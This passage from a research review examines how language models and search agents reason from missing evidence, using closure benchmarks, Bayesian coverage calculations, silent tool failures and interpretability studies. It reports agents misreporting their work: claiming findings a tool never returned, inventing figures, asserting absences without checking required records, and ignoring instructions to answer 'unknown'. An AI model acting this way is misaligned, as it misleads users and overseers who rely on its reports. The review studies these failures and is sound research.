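| Structured | 20.4% / 14.0% | 13.3% / 11.0% | 55.6% / 1.9% |
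| Structured and reasoning | 24.6% / 4.0% | 17.6% / 6.6% | 40.3% / 1.6% |

Stating the rule improved overall accuracy for all three models. Most further changes reduced one kind of error but increased the other. Telling Qwen to be cautious halved its over-closure but more than doubled its under-closure. Self-checking shifted Qwen even further towards "unknown" but made Gemma more likely to answer "no".

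Step-by-step reasoning was the most useful addition to the rule. It improved Qwen and Haiku on complete sources but made them slightly worse on implied and misleading partial sources. When the researchers added reasoning to the structured prompt, accuracy on misleading partial sources fell by 29.8 percentage points for Qwen and 37.2 for Haiku, while Gemma's rose by 19.9.

Qwen's answers on the implied pairs show why moving errors around is different from fixing them:

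| Prompt | "No" for complete sources | "No" for partial sources | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 86.5% | 75.3% | 11.2 points |
| Rule | 89.7% | 80.1% | 9.6 points |
| Rule and caution | 72.1% | 63.8% | 8.3 points |
| Rule and self-check | 53.8% | 42.3% | 11.5 points |

With self-checking, Qwen correctly answered "unknown" for 57.7% of the partial sources, the best result of any model and prompt. It did this by answering "no" less often for all sources, and it barely improved at distinguishing a master index from a highlights digest. The largest difference between the two kinds of source for any model was 17.7 points, for Haiku with the structured prompt.

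The structured answers also give some idea of where the mistakes begin. For each wrong answer, a script looked for the first field that did not match the benchmark's own description:

| First field that was wrong | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of the question | 24.4% | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Coverage of the evidence | 50.1% | 45.4% | 72.0% |
| Final judgment | 25.5% | 30.7% | 1.3% |

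The models' first mistake was usually in describing the evidence, for example by treating a partial source as complete. The exact shares are less certain, because a rule-based script may reject a correct description that is worded unexpectedly. The fields also show only what the model wrote, which may not be how it reached its answer.

### Real proceedings and drug labels

The second part of CROWN-QA uses real conference proceedings from the ACL Anthology (an archive of research on language processing) and real drug labels from DailyMed (a US government website). It has 533 questions, each with three versions of the evidence. For the proceedings, the model gets every title from two collections, every title from just one of them, or only some of the titles from both. Only the first version justifies a "no" to a question about both collections.

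| Correct answers, proceedings | Both collections, complete | One collection, complete | Some titles from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rule | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Haiku, rule | 99.2% | 32.7% | 3.0% |
| Gemma, rule | 99.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen, rule and reasoning | 88.7% | 99.6% | 66.5% |
| Haiku, rule and reasoning | 100.0% | 98.1% | 27.8% |
| Gemma, rule and reasoning | 100.0% | 93.6% | 3.4% |

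Given the same rule, Qwen answered "unknown" every time and Gemma almost always answered "no". Reasoning nearly eliminated errors on the scope mismatches, but Haiku and Gemma still usually treated a selection of titles as the whole list.

The models did much better on the drug labels. One question asks whether the warnings section of the label for atropine contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The model gets the whole section, one subsection, or the label's highlights, which include a notice that they do not contain all the information needed to use the drug. With the rule and reasoning, the models got between 85% and 100% right on every version. The notice probably helped, which suggests that an easy precaution when giving a model a list is to state what it covers and whether it is complete.

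### Larger models with stated coverage

Nobody seems to have published CROWN-QA results for larger models. The nearest test is *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026), which includes DeepSeek V4 Pro, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. *ClosureBench* is easier in one important way, because the prompt states which kinds of fact the record covers completely and the models only have to follow that statement.

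In one scenario, Service F has passed its unit tests. A service may go into production if it has passed its unit tests and has deployment approval, but the record does not mention approval for Service F. Asked whether Service F may go into production, a model should answer "unknown" if the record is incomplete and "false" if it is complete. In a third version, the record is complete only for certain kinds of fact, so the answer depends on whether the fact in question is one of them. The benchmark has 320 scenarios, and in 192 of them the correct answer changes between versions. The table covers those 192:

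| Model | All three versions right | Third version, fact covered ("false") | Third version, fact not covered ("unknown") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.3% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 78.5% | 57.0% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.4% | 62.2% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 68.8% | 49.7% | 100.0% |
| Mistral Small | 27.6% | 31.6% | 31.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 18.2% | 4.5% | 52.4% |

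Most of these errors are under-closure, where a model answers "unknown" although the record justifies "false". The main problem in CROWN-QA was the opposite. The three models in the middle of the ranking often made under-closure errors but never treated an incomplete record as complete. One possible reason is that the benchmark tests only whether the record is complete for the fact in question. A model might reason that an approval could exist without appearing in the record, and so answer "unknown" even though the prompt rules this out. The formal wording may also encourage caution. Llama 4 Maverick, from 2025, beat four models from 2026, so newer models are not necessarily better at this.

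Under-closure wastes time when a model has to act, because the model asks for information it doesn't need. Belardinelli and colleagues also asked the models to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked for more information in 21.8% of the cases where the record already justified a denial, and Mistral Medium 3.5 did so in 23.4%.

Models can also make the opposite error when there are several sources. In a test with one complete and one partial source, DeepSeek V4 Flash treated silence in the partial source as a "no" in 29.7% of the relevant cases, although it had never treated an incomplete record as complete in the simpler test. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5 never made this mistake.

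In another test, the researchers first declared the record complete for everything, then narrowed the declaration but still covered the fact in question. The answer should have stayed "false", but Mistral Medium 3.5 went back to "unknown" in a third of these cases.

None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026. Some evidence suggests that leading models also occasionally treat an incomplete record as complete. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) describes agents that receive five search results, the most the tool can return, and assume there are no others.

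### Coverage as a probability

The rule treats a source as complete or not, whereas Bayes' rule allows for everything in between. Suppose a source shows a random share c of the relevant items and makes no false entries. If the item exists, the chance that the source doesn't show it is 1 − c. If the item doesn't exist, the source certainly doesn't show it. The likelihood ratio for silence is therefore:

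P(silence | item exists) / P(silence | item does not exist) = (1 − c) / 1 = 1 − c

If p is the probability that the item exists before anyone looks at the source, the probability afterwards is:

P(item exists | silence) = p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

| Coverage c | Chance the item exists, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 44% | 8.2% |
| 0.50 | 33% | 5.3% |
| 0.80 | 17% | 2.2% |
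| 0.95 | 4.8% | 0.55% |
| 1.00 | 0% | 0% |

If a record includes 95% of the items that exist (a coverage of 0.95), an item's absence from it is strong evidence that the item doesn't exist, because it reduces the odds of existence to one-twentieth of their previous value. The benchmark's correct answer is still "unknown", as it is at a coverage of 0.20.

Finding no match can be even stronger evidence when several items would count as a "yes". If three MLConf papers had titles containing the phrase, a source listing a random 80% of a large set of titles would omit all three only about 0.8% of the time. Finding none therefore makes three matching papers very unlikely, although the source could still have omitted a single one.

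Real sources rarely contain a random sample of papers. A highlights digest probably includes most prize-winning papers and few of the others, so its coverage depends on which paper the question is about. The top-20 search in the benchmark's example is also far from random. If someone searched for "calibrated retrieval" and the search engine worked properly, a title containing that phrase should appear near the top. Twenty results without it would then be good evidence that no such paper exists, much better than 20 titles picked at random. If the search used different keywords, the results might provide almost no evidence either way.

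### Whether two labels are enough

A person who has to answer "no" or "unknown" needs to decide how much risk of a wrong "no" is acceptable. Let t be the highest acceptable probability that the item exists after all. Rearranging the formula gives the coverage needed for a "no", when p is greater than t:

c ≥ (p − t) / [p(1 − t)]

If a doctor accepts a 1% risk and the starting chance of an allergy is 10%, the record must cover at least 91% of allergies to support a no. If the starting chance is 50%, it must cover 99%. If the doctor accepts no risk, the record must cover every allergy, whatever the starting chance. The benchmark uses this zero-risk rule.

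This strict rule gives every test question a definite answer without requiring agreement on a starting probability or an acceptable risk. It also suits uses where "no" amounts to a guarantee, such as certifying that an applicant is not on an exclusion list. But it counts a "no" based on a source with 95% coverage as the same error as a "no" based on one with 5%. A model whose answer would be "almost certainly not" cannot give it, and may choose "no" because that is closer to what the evidence supports than "unknown".

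That could explain some of the over-closure, but probably not most of the failure on implied coverage. If Qwen were judging coverage well and only accepting more risk than the benchmark allows, a more cautious prompt should have made it reject highlights digests much more often than master indexes. Instead, it rejected both more often, and the difference stayed small. Gemma's results are less informative because it answered "no" to every implied source under most prompts.

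A third label helps only if it separates the right cases. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026) includes a prompt for extracting facts from hospital discharge summaries, with the labels "yes", "no" and "not_documented". The model is instructed to use "no" only when the note contains an explicit denial, and not to treat the absence of a mention as evidence of absence. This is sensible for recording what a note contains, since a discharge summary doesn't mention everything. With a complete allergy list, though, the same instruction would prevent a justified "no" for an allergy that isn't listed. It would be better to store "not documented" together with a description of what the source covers, so that a doctor or a program can later decide whether to infer a "no".

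Another option is to ask the model for a probability. The model could then distinguish a source with 95% coverage from one with 20%, but the probability would be useful only if the model's confidence responded properly to the evidence.

### Confidence when some of the evidence is missing

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested how confidence responds when a model receives only part of the evidence for an answer. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o questions with all of the supporting sentences, with about half of them, or with none, and asked for an answer and a level of confidence. For GPT-4o, each cell shows average confidence, then accuracy:

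| Questions | No evidence | About half | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 92.5% / 73.0% | 94.8% / 82.0% | 98.6% / 91.5% |
| Trivia | 91.5% / 94.0% | 90.9% / 94.5% | 93.3% / 96.0% |
| Mathematics | 92.4% / 24.0% | 96.0% / 77.4% | 99.1% / 97.0% |

The models' confidence mostly fell when evidence was missing, but much less than their accuracy did. When half of the supporting sentences were missing from the mathematics questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by almost 20 percentage points and its confidence by only three. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell by 28 points and its confidence by four.

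Kim and colleagues also gave the models evidence from other questions. Irrelevant passages should leave confidence unchanged, but both models usually became less confident, and their accuracy usually fell. The effect was smaller when the passage came from a completely different subject.

These experiments measure what happens when helpful evidence is missing, not whether models can draw a conclusion from its absence. The models had no information that sentences were missing or how likely a complete source would be to include them. Both models are old, so newer tests of Bayesian updating are a better guide to what models can do now.

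In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven models the results of coin flips and compared their predictions with Bayes' rule. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the probability of heads on the next flip is (1 + number of heads) / (2 + number of flips), so after 18 flips without a head it should be 1/20, or 5%. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0% or 100%. The models came from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and had between 3 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers read the predictions from the probabilities of the answer options, with no written reasoning first.

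Models estimate probabilities from evidence much more accurately when they reason before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models the results of experiments on invented proteins and asked for the probability of each of eight protein classes. The prompt included the starting probabilities and the exact chances of each experimental result. The models' answers were far from the probabilities given by Bayes' rule when they didn't reason, but recent models came very close with reasoning in the simpler version of the task. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes reported the output of simulations it had not run. When it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct probabilities.

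Even so, a single stated probability may be unreliable. When Filbry and colleagues asked about related events in separate conversations, the models' answers usually contradicted each other, for example by adding up to more than 100%. Within one conversation, Gemini's answers were inconsistent in only 10% of cases. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, also from 2026, reports that models' updates deviate more from Bayes' rule as an interaction gets longer.

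A recent model that can reason and run code should therefore be able to apply the coverage formula easily once it has p and c. Filbry and colleagues supplied the equivalent numbers in their prompts, but a list of paper titles doesn't include a value for c. None of these studies asked a model to estimate how likely a highlights digest is to include a particular paper. CROWN-QA comes closest, and its results suggest that small models would estimate this badly.

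## Searching, finding nothing and reporting an absence

The models in the CROWN-QA benchmark received a list and a description of where it came from. An agent that does its own searching has to work out both for itself. Suppose a hospital's agent has to check whether a patient is allergic to penicillin, and reports that it found no such allergy. Any of these outcomes could lie behind that report:

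| Outcome of the search | Example | Evidence against an allergy |
|---|---|---|
| The lookup worked and found no match | The allergy database opened the patient's record, which has no entry for penicillin | As strong as the database's coverage allows |
| The lookup failed | The database timed out | None |
| The agent searched the wrong place | It read only the patient's appointment letters | Very little |
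| The search tool returned irrelevant passages | The tool always returns five passages, and all five were about other drugs | Depends on how reliably the tool puts matching passages first |

By the earlier coverage formula, finding nothing in a working database with coverage c multiplies the odds of an allergy by 1 − c. Now suppose there is also a probability f that the lookup failed in a way that looks like an empty result. The likelihood ratio becomes:

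P(nothing found | allergy) / P(nothing found | no allergy) = 1 − c(1 − f)

Suppose the database lists 95% of allergies, the starting chance of an allergy is 50%, and there is a 30% chance that the lookup failed unnoticed. An empty result lowers the chance of an allergy only to 25%, compared with 4.8% if the lookup were certain to have worked. Even a database that listed every allergy would lower it only to 23%, so the agent would gain much more from checking that the lookup worked than from finding a better database.

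Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution*, make a similar distinction for auditing what a computer system has done. An auditor may have failed to find a record in one search, may know that it is nowhere in the available records, or may know that it never arrived. The second claim requires a reason to think the search covered every relevant record. The third also requires a history of what arrived, because someone may have deleted the record since. Showing that a record exists requires only one valid copy.

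*Knowing When to Yield* (2026) applies a strict version of this to agents in a text-based simulation of a household. An agent may deny that an object is in a container only if it has inspected the container, received a complete list of its contents and not found the object on the list. It may not conclude anything about other places.

### Checking whether an agent looked

A user who reads only the agent's final answer can't tell which of these outcomes occurred. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) therefore scores agents partly on their traces, the records of the searches they ran and the documents they opened. One of its three parts, the Silence track, tests whether an agent checked the right places before saying that something did not happen.

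Each question in the test concerns an event that should have led to another, such as a customer complaint that should have led to a written review. The agent must say whether the second event happened, and the test lists the places it must check before answering. In some questions the event did happen, so an agent can't do well by always saying "no". The answer counts for 30% of the score and the search for 70%. Opening forbidden documents carries a further penalty, but this did not affect the Silence results.

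In one question, the agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had to say whether anyone had created a page involving Jamie on 2 March 2026 in Confluence, a program for shared documents. The page was one of 11 items on the list of required places, but the agent never opened it. It answered that Jamie had created no such page and that Sam had created the relevant one, citing a Zoom meeting and a different Confluence page. It scored 0 for the answer and 0.273 for the search, or 0.191 overall. The search score equals 3/11, which suggests the agent opened three of the required items, but the paper also reports its coverage as zero.

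Flynt then gave the question and the agent's answer to two LLM judges. Kimi-K2.6 rated the answer 0.90 and praised the agent for checking "all Confluence activity on that date". ChatGPT-5.5 rated it 0.85.

Neither judge saw the trace or the correct answer, so neither could have known what the agent had opened. The case is good evidence that a judge shouldn't assess a claim of absence from the wording alone, but it doesn't show how well a judge would do with the trace and the list of required places. It also isn't the best example of why searches should be scored, because the page existed and an ordinary answer key would have caught the agent's mistake. Scoring the search matters most when "no" is correct but the agent gave that answer without looking, and Flynt doesn't work through such a case.

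Across the 39 Silence questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 0.421 for its searches and 0.359 for its answers. Without tools, its answers averaged 0.487, which is close to guessing. The two answer scores differ by the equivalent of five questions, which could be due to chance, but access to the records didn't help much.

These results come from one model and one author, who also wrote the simulator that produced the fictional company's records. Anyone who uses the method elsewhere must decide which places an agent has to check. GroundEval drafts that list by recording an agent at work, so any place the agent never visits will be missing unless a human reviewer adds it.

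### Search tools that always return something

Most search tools return a fixed number of passages even when nothing in their index answers the question. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tested how agents behave if the tool reports a failed search instead.

The researchers used 557 questions and an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. Agents answered each question once with the full index and once with the answer removed. To remove an answer, the researchers deleted the articles that supported it and any other passage that contained it. They then checked all 266,969 passages that agents had seen in the second condition and found the answer in none of them. A correct answer in that condition had to come from what the model had learned in training.

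With the ordinary tool, agents gave many wrong answers to these questions, and 65% of those answers copied words from an irrelevant passage. The researchers then replaced the tool's usual reply with one of five others, without telling the agents that this could happen:

- **Bare code:** a code meaning "null result".
- **Empty list:** a list of results with nothing in it.
- **Explanation:** the code, a sentence stating that the search found no reliable results, and another stating that the index may lack the information.
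- **Directive:** the explanation, plus a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown".
- **Warning:** the usual passages, with a note that they may be irrelevant.

The table shows how often four of the seven agents abstained when the answer was missing, averaged over the two sets of questions. The last row is for the ordinary tool with an extra instruction to answer "unknown" if the results did not support an answer. This instruction was in the system prompt, the text a developer uses to set an agent's general behaviour.

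| Reply from the tool | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual passages | 13.8% | 28.2% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Warning | 18.3% | 29.4% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Bare code | 89.7% | 49.7% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Empty list | 91.2% | 48.5% | 2.8% | not tested |
| Explanation | 94.0% | 57.3% | 2.8% | 3.7% |
| Directive | 96.8% | 80.7% | 5.5% | 6.4% |
| Usual passages, instruction in system prompt | 18.6% | 36.1% | 14.0% | 20.7% |

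For Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Haiku together, the explanation raised abstention from 24.4% to 83.7% and cut wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. The warning had almost no effect, apparently because the agents could still see and use the passages.

Search-R1, a smaller model trained to search, almost never abstained. Its training rewarded only correct answers, so it gained nothing by answering "unknown". In 72% of the wrong answers it gave after the search tool refused, its reasoning described finding something that the tool had not returned. In one case the tool refused four times in a row, and the model then wrote that it had "found out" who Laertes's father was.

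Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also kept answering. The explanation raised their combined abstention rate only from 1.4% to 3.2%.

### Whether answering from memory is an error

After the explained refusal, Sonnet and Opus answered 39% of the questions correctly from memory and about 43% incorrectly. Most of the remaining runs ended with no answer. The 43% is probably a little too high, because the automatic scoring sometimes marks a correct answer as wrong.

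Not all of this is clearly an error. The standard prompt told agents to use the search tool and to answer "unknown" if they could not answer the question, but a model that remembers the answer can answer it. The refusal was also evidence only about the index, so failing to find an article about a film is no reason to doubt that the film had a director.

However, the models were wrong slightly more often than they were right. If a correct answer earns one point and "unknown" earns nothing, answering as they did scores better than saying "unknown" only if a wrong answer loses less than about 0.9 points. Answering this way may be acceptable for trivia questions, but not in a hospital. The user also needs to know that the answer came from memory, because someone who asked for a search will probably assume that a document supports it.

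The results with the extra instruction are easier to judge, because an agent told to answer "unknown" when the search results contain no supporting evidence is disobeying if it answers from memory. The models answered "unknown" for only 17.3% of the questions, though some of their other answers may have come from misreading an irrelevant passage.

### How a tool could know that its search failed

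In the main experiment, the tool refused whenever the researchers had deleted the answer. A real search tool has to estimate whether its results contain the answer, and Chandradevan and colleagues tried several ways of doing so. The table below shows how often Qwen3-8B received at least one refusal, averaged over the two sets of questions. The last column is the first rate divided by the second.

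| Method | Answer missing | Answer present | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of keyword-match scores | 26.5% | 6.2% | 4.3 |
| Small relevance model, strict cut-off | 32.5% | 5.2% | 6.3 |
| Small relevance model, looser cut-off | 53.7% | 9.8% | 5.5 |
| LLM judge that rejects passages | 66.1% | 31.4% | 2.1 |

The LLM judge detected the most failed searches, but it also refused so often when the answer was present that its refusals are the weakest evidence that an answer is missing. If an agent reliably obeys refusals, each false refusal also stops it from answering a question it might have got right.

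### Recognising a useless source and carrying on

A capable agent might not need a refusal, since it can see that the results are irrelevant. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents act on that judgment. The agents answered questions by searching a small set of paragraphs and could take up to eight actions. In some runs, the researchers replaced every result with a paragraph from an unrelated question. They also asked each model whether each result was useful, but did so in a copy of the conversation so that the question would not affect the agent's next action.

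The models called 97% to 100% of the failing source's results useless, but most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, Qwen3-8B stopped searching and answered on one of 292 questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on one of 284. When the researchers made Haiku answer at that point, it got 114 of the 284 right.

A run of useless results is good evidence that something is wrong with the source. Suppose that 10% of sources are broken and that a working source returns a useless result half the time. If the results are independent, five useless ones in a row raise the chance that the source is broken from 10% to 78%. An agent that ignores this may use all its actions on a broken source and then report that it found nothing.

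Agents might stop after many useless results just because time has passed. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues compared runs at the same step:

Δ = P(agent answers | every result so far useless) − P(agent answers | latest result useless, an earlier one useful)

An agent that stops because useless results have piled up should have a positive Δ, and one that stops based only on how long it has been searching should have a Δ of zero. The four open models had values between −0.11 and −0.02, so they were slightly *less* likely to stop when every result had been useless.

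The researchers then told the agents more. The table shows the share of questions each agent answered correctly, averaged over six conditions that ranged from a source that always worked to one that never did. The rule required an agent to answer after five useless results in a row. In the last column, the program running the agent enforced the rule by removing every option except answering.

| Model | No help | Told how many actions remain | Told the rule | Rule enforced |
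|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 32.8% | 20.6% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3% | 31.2% | 26.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 46.4% | 43.9% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 58.1% | 52.6% | 57.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.1% | – | – | 59.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (100 questions) | 63.2% | – | – | 65.3% |

Telling agents how many actions remained worked about as well as enforcing the rule, and much better for Qwen2.5-7B. But the smaller models then mostly waited until the last action to answer. When the researchers doubled the limit to 16, these models waited until the sixteenth action and gained nothing, which matters only if each search takes time or money. The agents also didn't use a running count of useless results to decide when to stop.

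Claude Sonnet 5 was a partial exception. It was somewhat more likely to stop after failing for longer, but it still used all its actions on 45% of the questions where the rule would have stopped it.

These failures were easy to recognise. When the false results were on the right topic, the models called between 76% and 97% of them useless and were more likely to stop. Even then, they answered after five useless results on at most 23% of questions. The threshold of five also suits this test, where any source that recovers does so after at most three failures. A different threshold might be right for a real source.

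The two studies reward opposite behaviour. Chandradevan and colleagues wanted agents to answer "unknown" when the search failed, whereas Zhang and colleagues counted an unanswered question as wrong and wanted agents to fall back on memory. Neither study gives separate credit for reporting that the source seems to be broken and then offering an answer from memory, labelled as such, which would often be the most useful reply.

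### Queries that fail without an error

Irrelevant passages at least look irrelevant. A zero from a database gives no hint of whether the query worked. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, studied this problem in commercial APIs (application programming interfaces), which are services that other programs query. They sent four versions of a query to a service that searches for people by seniority and by the size of their company:

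| Seniority | Company size | People found |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | not specified | 160,884 |

The service uses the term "vp" and writes the range "51 to 200 employees" with a comma. It returned no people when the query contained "vice_president" instead, and it ignored company size when the query had a hyphen in the range. All four replies had a success status code.

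Li and colleagues then gave 12 models ordinary questions, such as how many people work in engineering at US companies. The service's documentation gave only one example of the department names it accepted, and "engineering" was not an accepted name. In 94 runs, the agent's last query returned no results. In 41% of these runs, the agent told the user there were no such people, and in 28% it did so without any caveat. One answered, "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies." In 12% of the runs, the agent made up a figure, such as five to seven million.

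Agents tried another search term in 11 of the 94 runs but never recovered. Those looking for information security staff tried "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the accepted term was "it". One agent looking for engineers removed the department filter and got 42.6 million people across all departments.

The agent should have been able to use common sense here. US companies employ engineers, so finding none was strong evidence that the search had failed. The agent would have no such clue on a less familiar question, such as whether a small company employed a toxicologist, where a result of zero would have looked reasonable.

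The best remedy was to list the accepted department names in the service's description, in a form that software could check. Failures then fell from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. In a wider test of 27 vendors, malformed queries produced a proper error in all 111 cases where software could check the value. Where only a written description gave the rule, 44 of 61 failed without an error. The researchers work for or are affiliated with the company that runs the gateway they used to reach these services. The tests of complete agent runs also relied on a model to classify the answers.

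### Tagging the result of each lookup

Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes that software should attach a status to every piece of evidence an agent needs. In the hospital example, the tags would work like this:

| Status | Meaning | What the agent may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The lookup returned a value | It can use the value |
| Empty match | The lookup worked and found nothing | "No", if the source's owner has decided that its coverage is good enough |
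| Lookup error | The lookup failed | Nothing about the allergy |
| Stale | The information is out of date | Nothing about the patient's current status |

If the agent does not resolve a required item, it must abstain or pass the case to a person, and name what is missing. Software must never turn a missing value into "zero" or "false". Otherwise, a database timeout can lead to a report that a factory has no spare capacity, and an unreachable monitoring system can lead to a report that there is no outage. An empty search result justifies a "no" only if the source is complete for the question, as in the rule that Min and colleagues use.

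Song has not tested the proposal in a controlled experiment. The best evidence for it comes from *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026), in which Gemini 2.5 Flash received tool results it could not use. When the result carried an error status, the model never gave a false answer or a false excuse under the researchers' standard prompt. With an "ok" status, it gave one 45.3% of the time when a placeholder hid the value, 23.3% when the value was corrupted and 8.1% when the result was empty.

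Sethi and colleagues also required the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before each answer, which reduced the overall rate from 14.10% to 0.87%. That instruction counts an empty result as a failure, which is reasonable for a bank balance because every account has one. But it would also stop the model from correctly answering "no" when a search of a complete allergy list finds nothing. Song's separate tag for an empty match avoids this problem.

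A status tag is reliable only if the software can detect what happened. The people-search service would have tagged its zero for "vice_president" as an empty match, and a search tool that returned five irrelevant passages would have tagged them as resolved. Incomplete results cause the same problem. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a service that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then describes as "the records". If the allergy entry is record 3,000, the agent won't receive it and may report that it doesn't exist.

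Agents handle incomplete data especially badly. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) compared how agents responded when the same tool call returned part of the data, an empty result or a message that the data was unavailable. Four agents gave false or unsupported answers in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with the message. In a larger set of runs with partial or corrupted data, 91% of the time they repeated the faulty call no more than once.

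An agent or the program running it can test a suspicious result with further queries. It can search for something it knows is in the database, or repeat the query without the filter, as Li and colleagues suggest. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, use arithmetic. For any two conditions A and B, the counts should satisfy:

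N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

If 1,000 records match A and the service ignores every filter on B, all three counts come back as 1,000 and the sum is wrong. Dip and colleagues found at least one kind of silent failure in 11 of 15 public research APIs. They then tested agents on a simulated service with such faults, and compared ways of acting on a failed check. The table shows the share of faulty runs that ended in a wrong count:

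| Action after a failed check | Seven open models | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| Warn the agent | 70.1% | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Warn it and allow "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
| Withhold the count | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

Most of these agents reported the number even after a warning that it was wrong. This suggests that software outside the model should ensure that a "lookup error" tag comes with no value for the agent to repeat. When the count was withheld, however, the open models' correct answers in faulty runs fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, and they nearly always replied that they could not determine the count. In many settings, an agent that cannot determine the count should also decline to act.

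The check catches only faults that make the counts inconsistent. On six new kinds of fault, it reduced wrong answers from 61.1% to 24.5%. It also can't detect poor coverage. If half of patients' allergies were missing from a hospital's database, the counts would still add up, and a search for penicillin would correctly return no match for many patients who are allergic to it.

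## Inferring from what the model does not remember

People also draw conclusions from gaps in their own memory. Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, describe asking a man whether he had ever shaken hands with Richard Nixon. He was sure he hadn't, because "It's not something that one would forget." If he couldn't remember meeting a minor diplomat, he would have much less reason to conclude that they had never met.

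Gentner and Collins expected the strength of this inference to depend on how important the missing fact would be and how much the person knew about the subject. They gave 14 undergraduates ten short scenarios, including one about a niece who remembers seeing an oriole and a starling. In some versions, the students judged how likely it was that someone who had seen those two birds had also seen a robin. In others, they read that the niece did not remember seeing a robin, and judged how likely it was that she had seen one and forgotten. The missing item was either memorable, like a robin, or less memorable, like a wren. The niece knew either a lot or very little about birds. The students gave ratings from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly):

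| Average rating | Memorable item | Less memorable item |
|---|---|---|
| No information about memory | 2.39 | 0.12 |
| The person does not remember it | −0.97 | −0.59 |

The missing memory lowered the rating by 3.36 points for memorable items and by 0.71 for the others. It also had a larger effect when an expert could not remember (an average of −1.46) than when a novice could not (−0.10). Both results fit the earlier coverage formula, because a person is more likely to remember a true fact if it is important or if they are an expert.

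A second experiment, with another 14 students, tested whether people who aren't told about someone's expertise judge it by how many similar things that person remembers. If so, failing to remember an elephant at the zoo should count for more when the person remembers five other animals than when they remember two. Instead, the missing memory lowered ratings more with two similar items (1.32 points) than with five (0.63). Gentner and Collins suspect that the longer lists drew attention to what the person had already seen, and away from how much they knew. The students were judging someone else's memory, so the experiments are a poor test of how people judge their own. But a user interpreting a model's failure to recognise a name is also judging someone else's memory, as the students were.

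### Features for known and unknown names

Suppose a doctor finds "Clutterine" in an old allergy record and asks a language model what it is. The name could be a misreading, an obscure drug, or a drug newer than the model's training data. The model has no list of drugs to check. Its knowledge is spread across the numbers adjusted during training, so a missing drug leaves no blank entry. A model trained only to continue text will produce something plausible. Claude 3.5 Haiku, run without its usual chat format, completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball".

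To do better, a model needs some internal sign that a name is unfamiliar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found one in Gemma 2, a family of small Google models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the cases in between.

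They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature j and each type of entity t, they calculated a score:

s(j, t) = share of known entities of type t that activate j − share of unknown entities of type t that activate j

They chose the known-entity feature whose lowest score across the four entity types was highest, so that it would work for players and songs alike. They found an unknown-entity feature the same way, with the subtraction reversed. The known-entity feature is active for "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-entity feature is active for "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Unknown-entity features were also more active for 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

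Changing these features changed the model's answers. On 100 questions about unknown entities, strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the smaller chat model decline almost every time, while removing it from the model's weights made it decline much less often. Strengthening the known-entity feature led the model to make up facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. The features were originally found in a version of Gemma trained only to continue text, so the later chat training seems to have used an existing signal.

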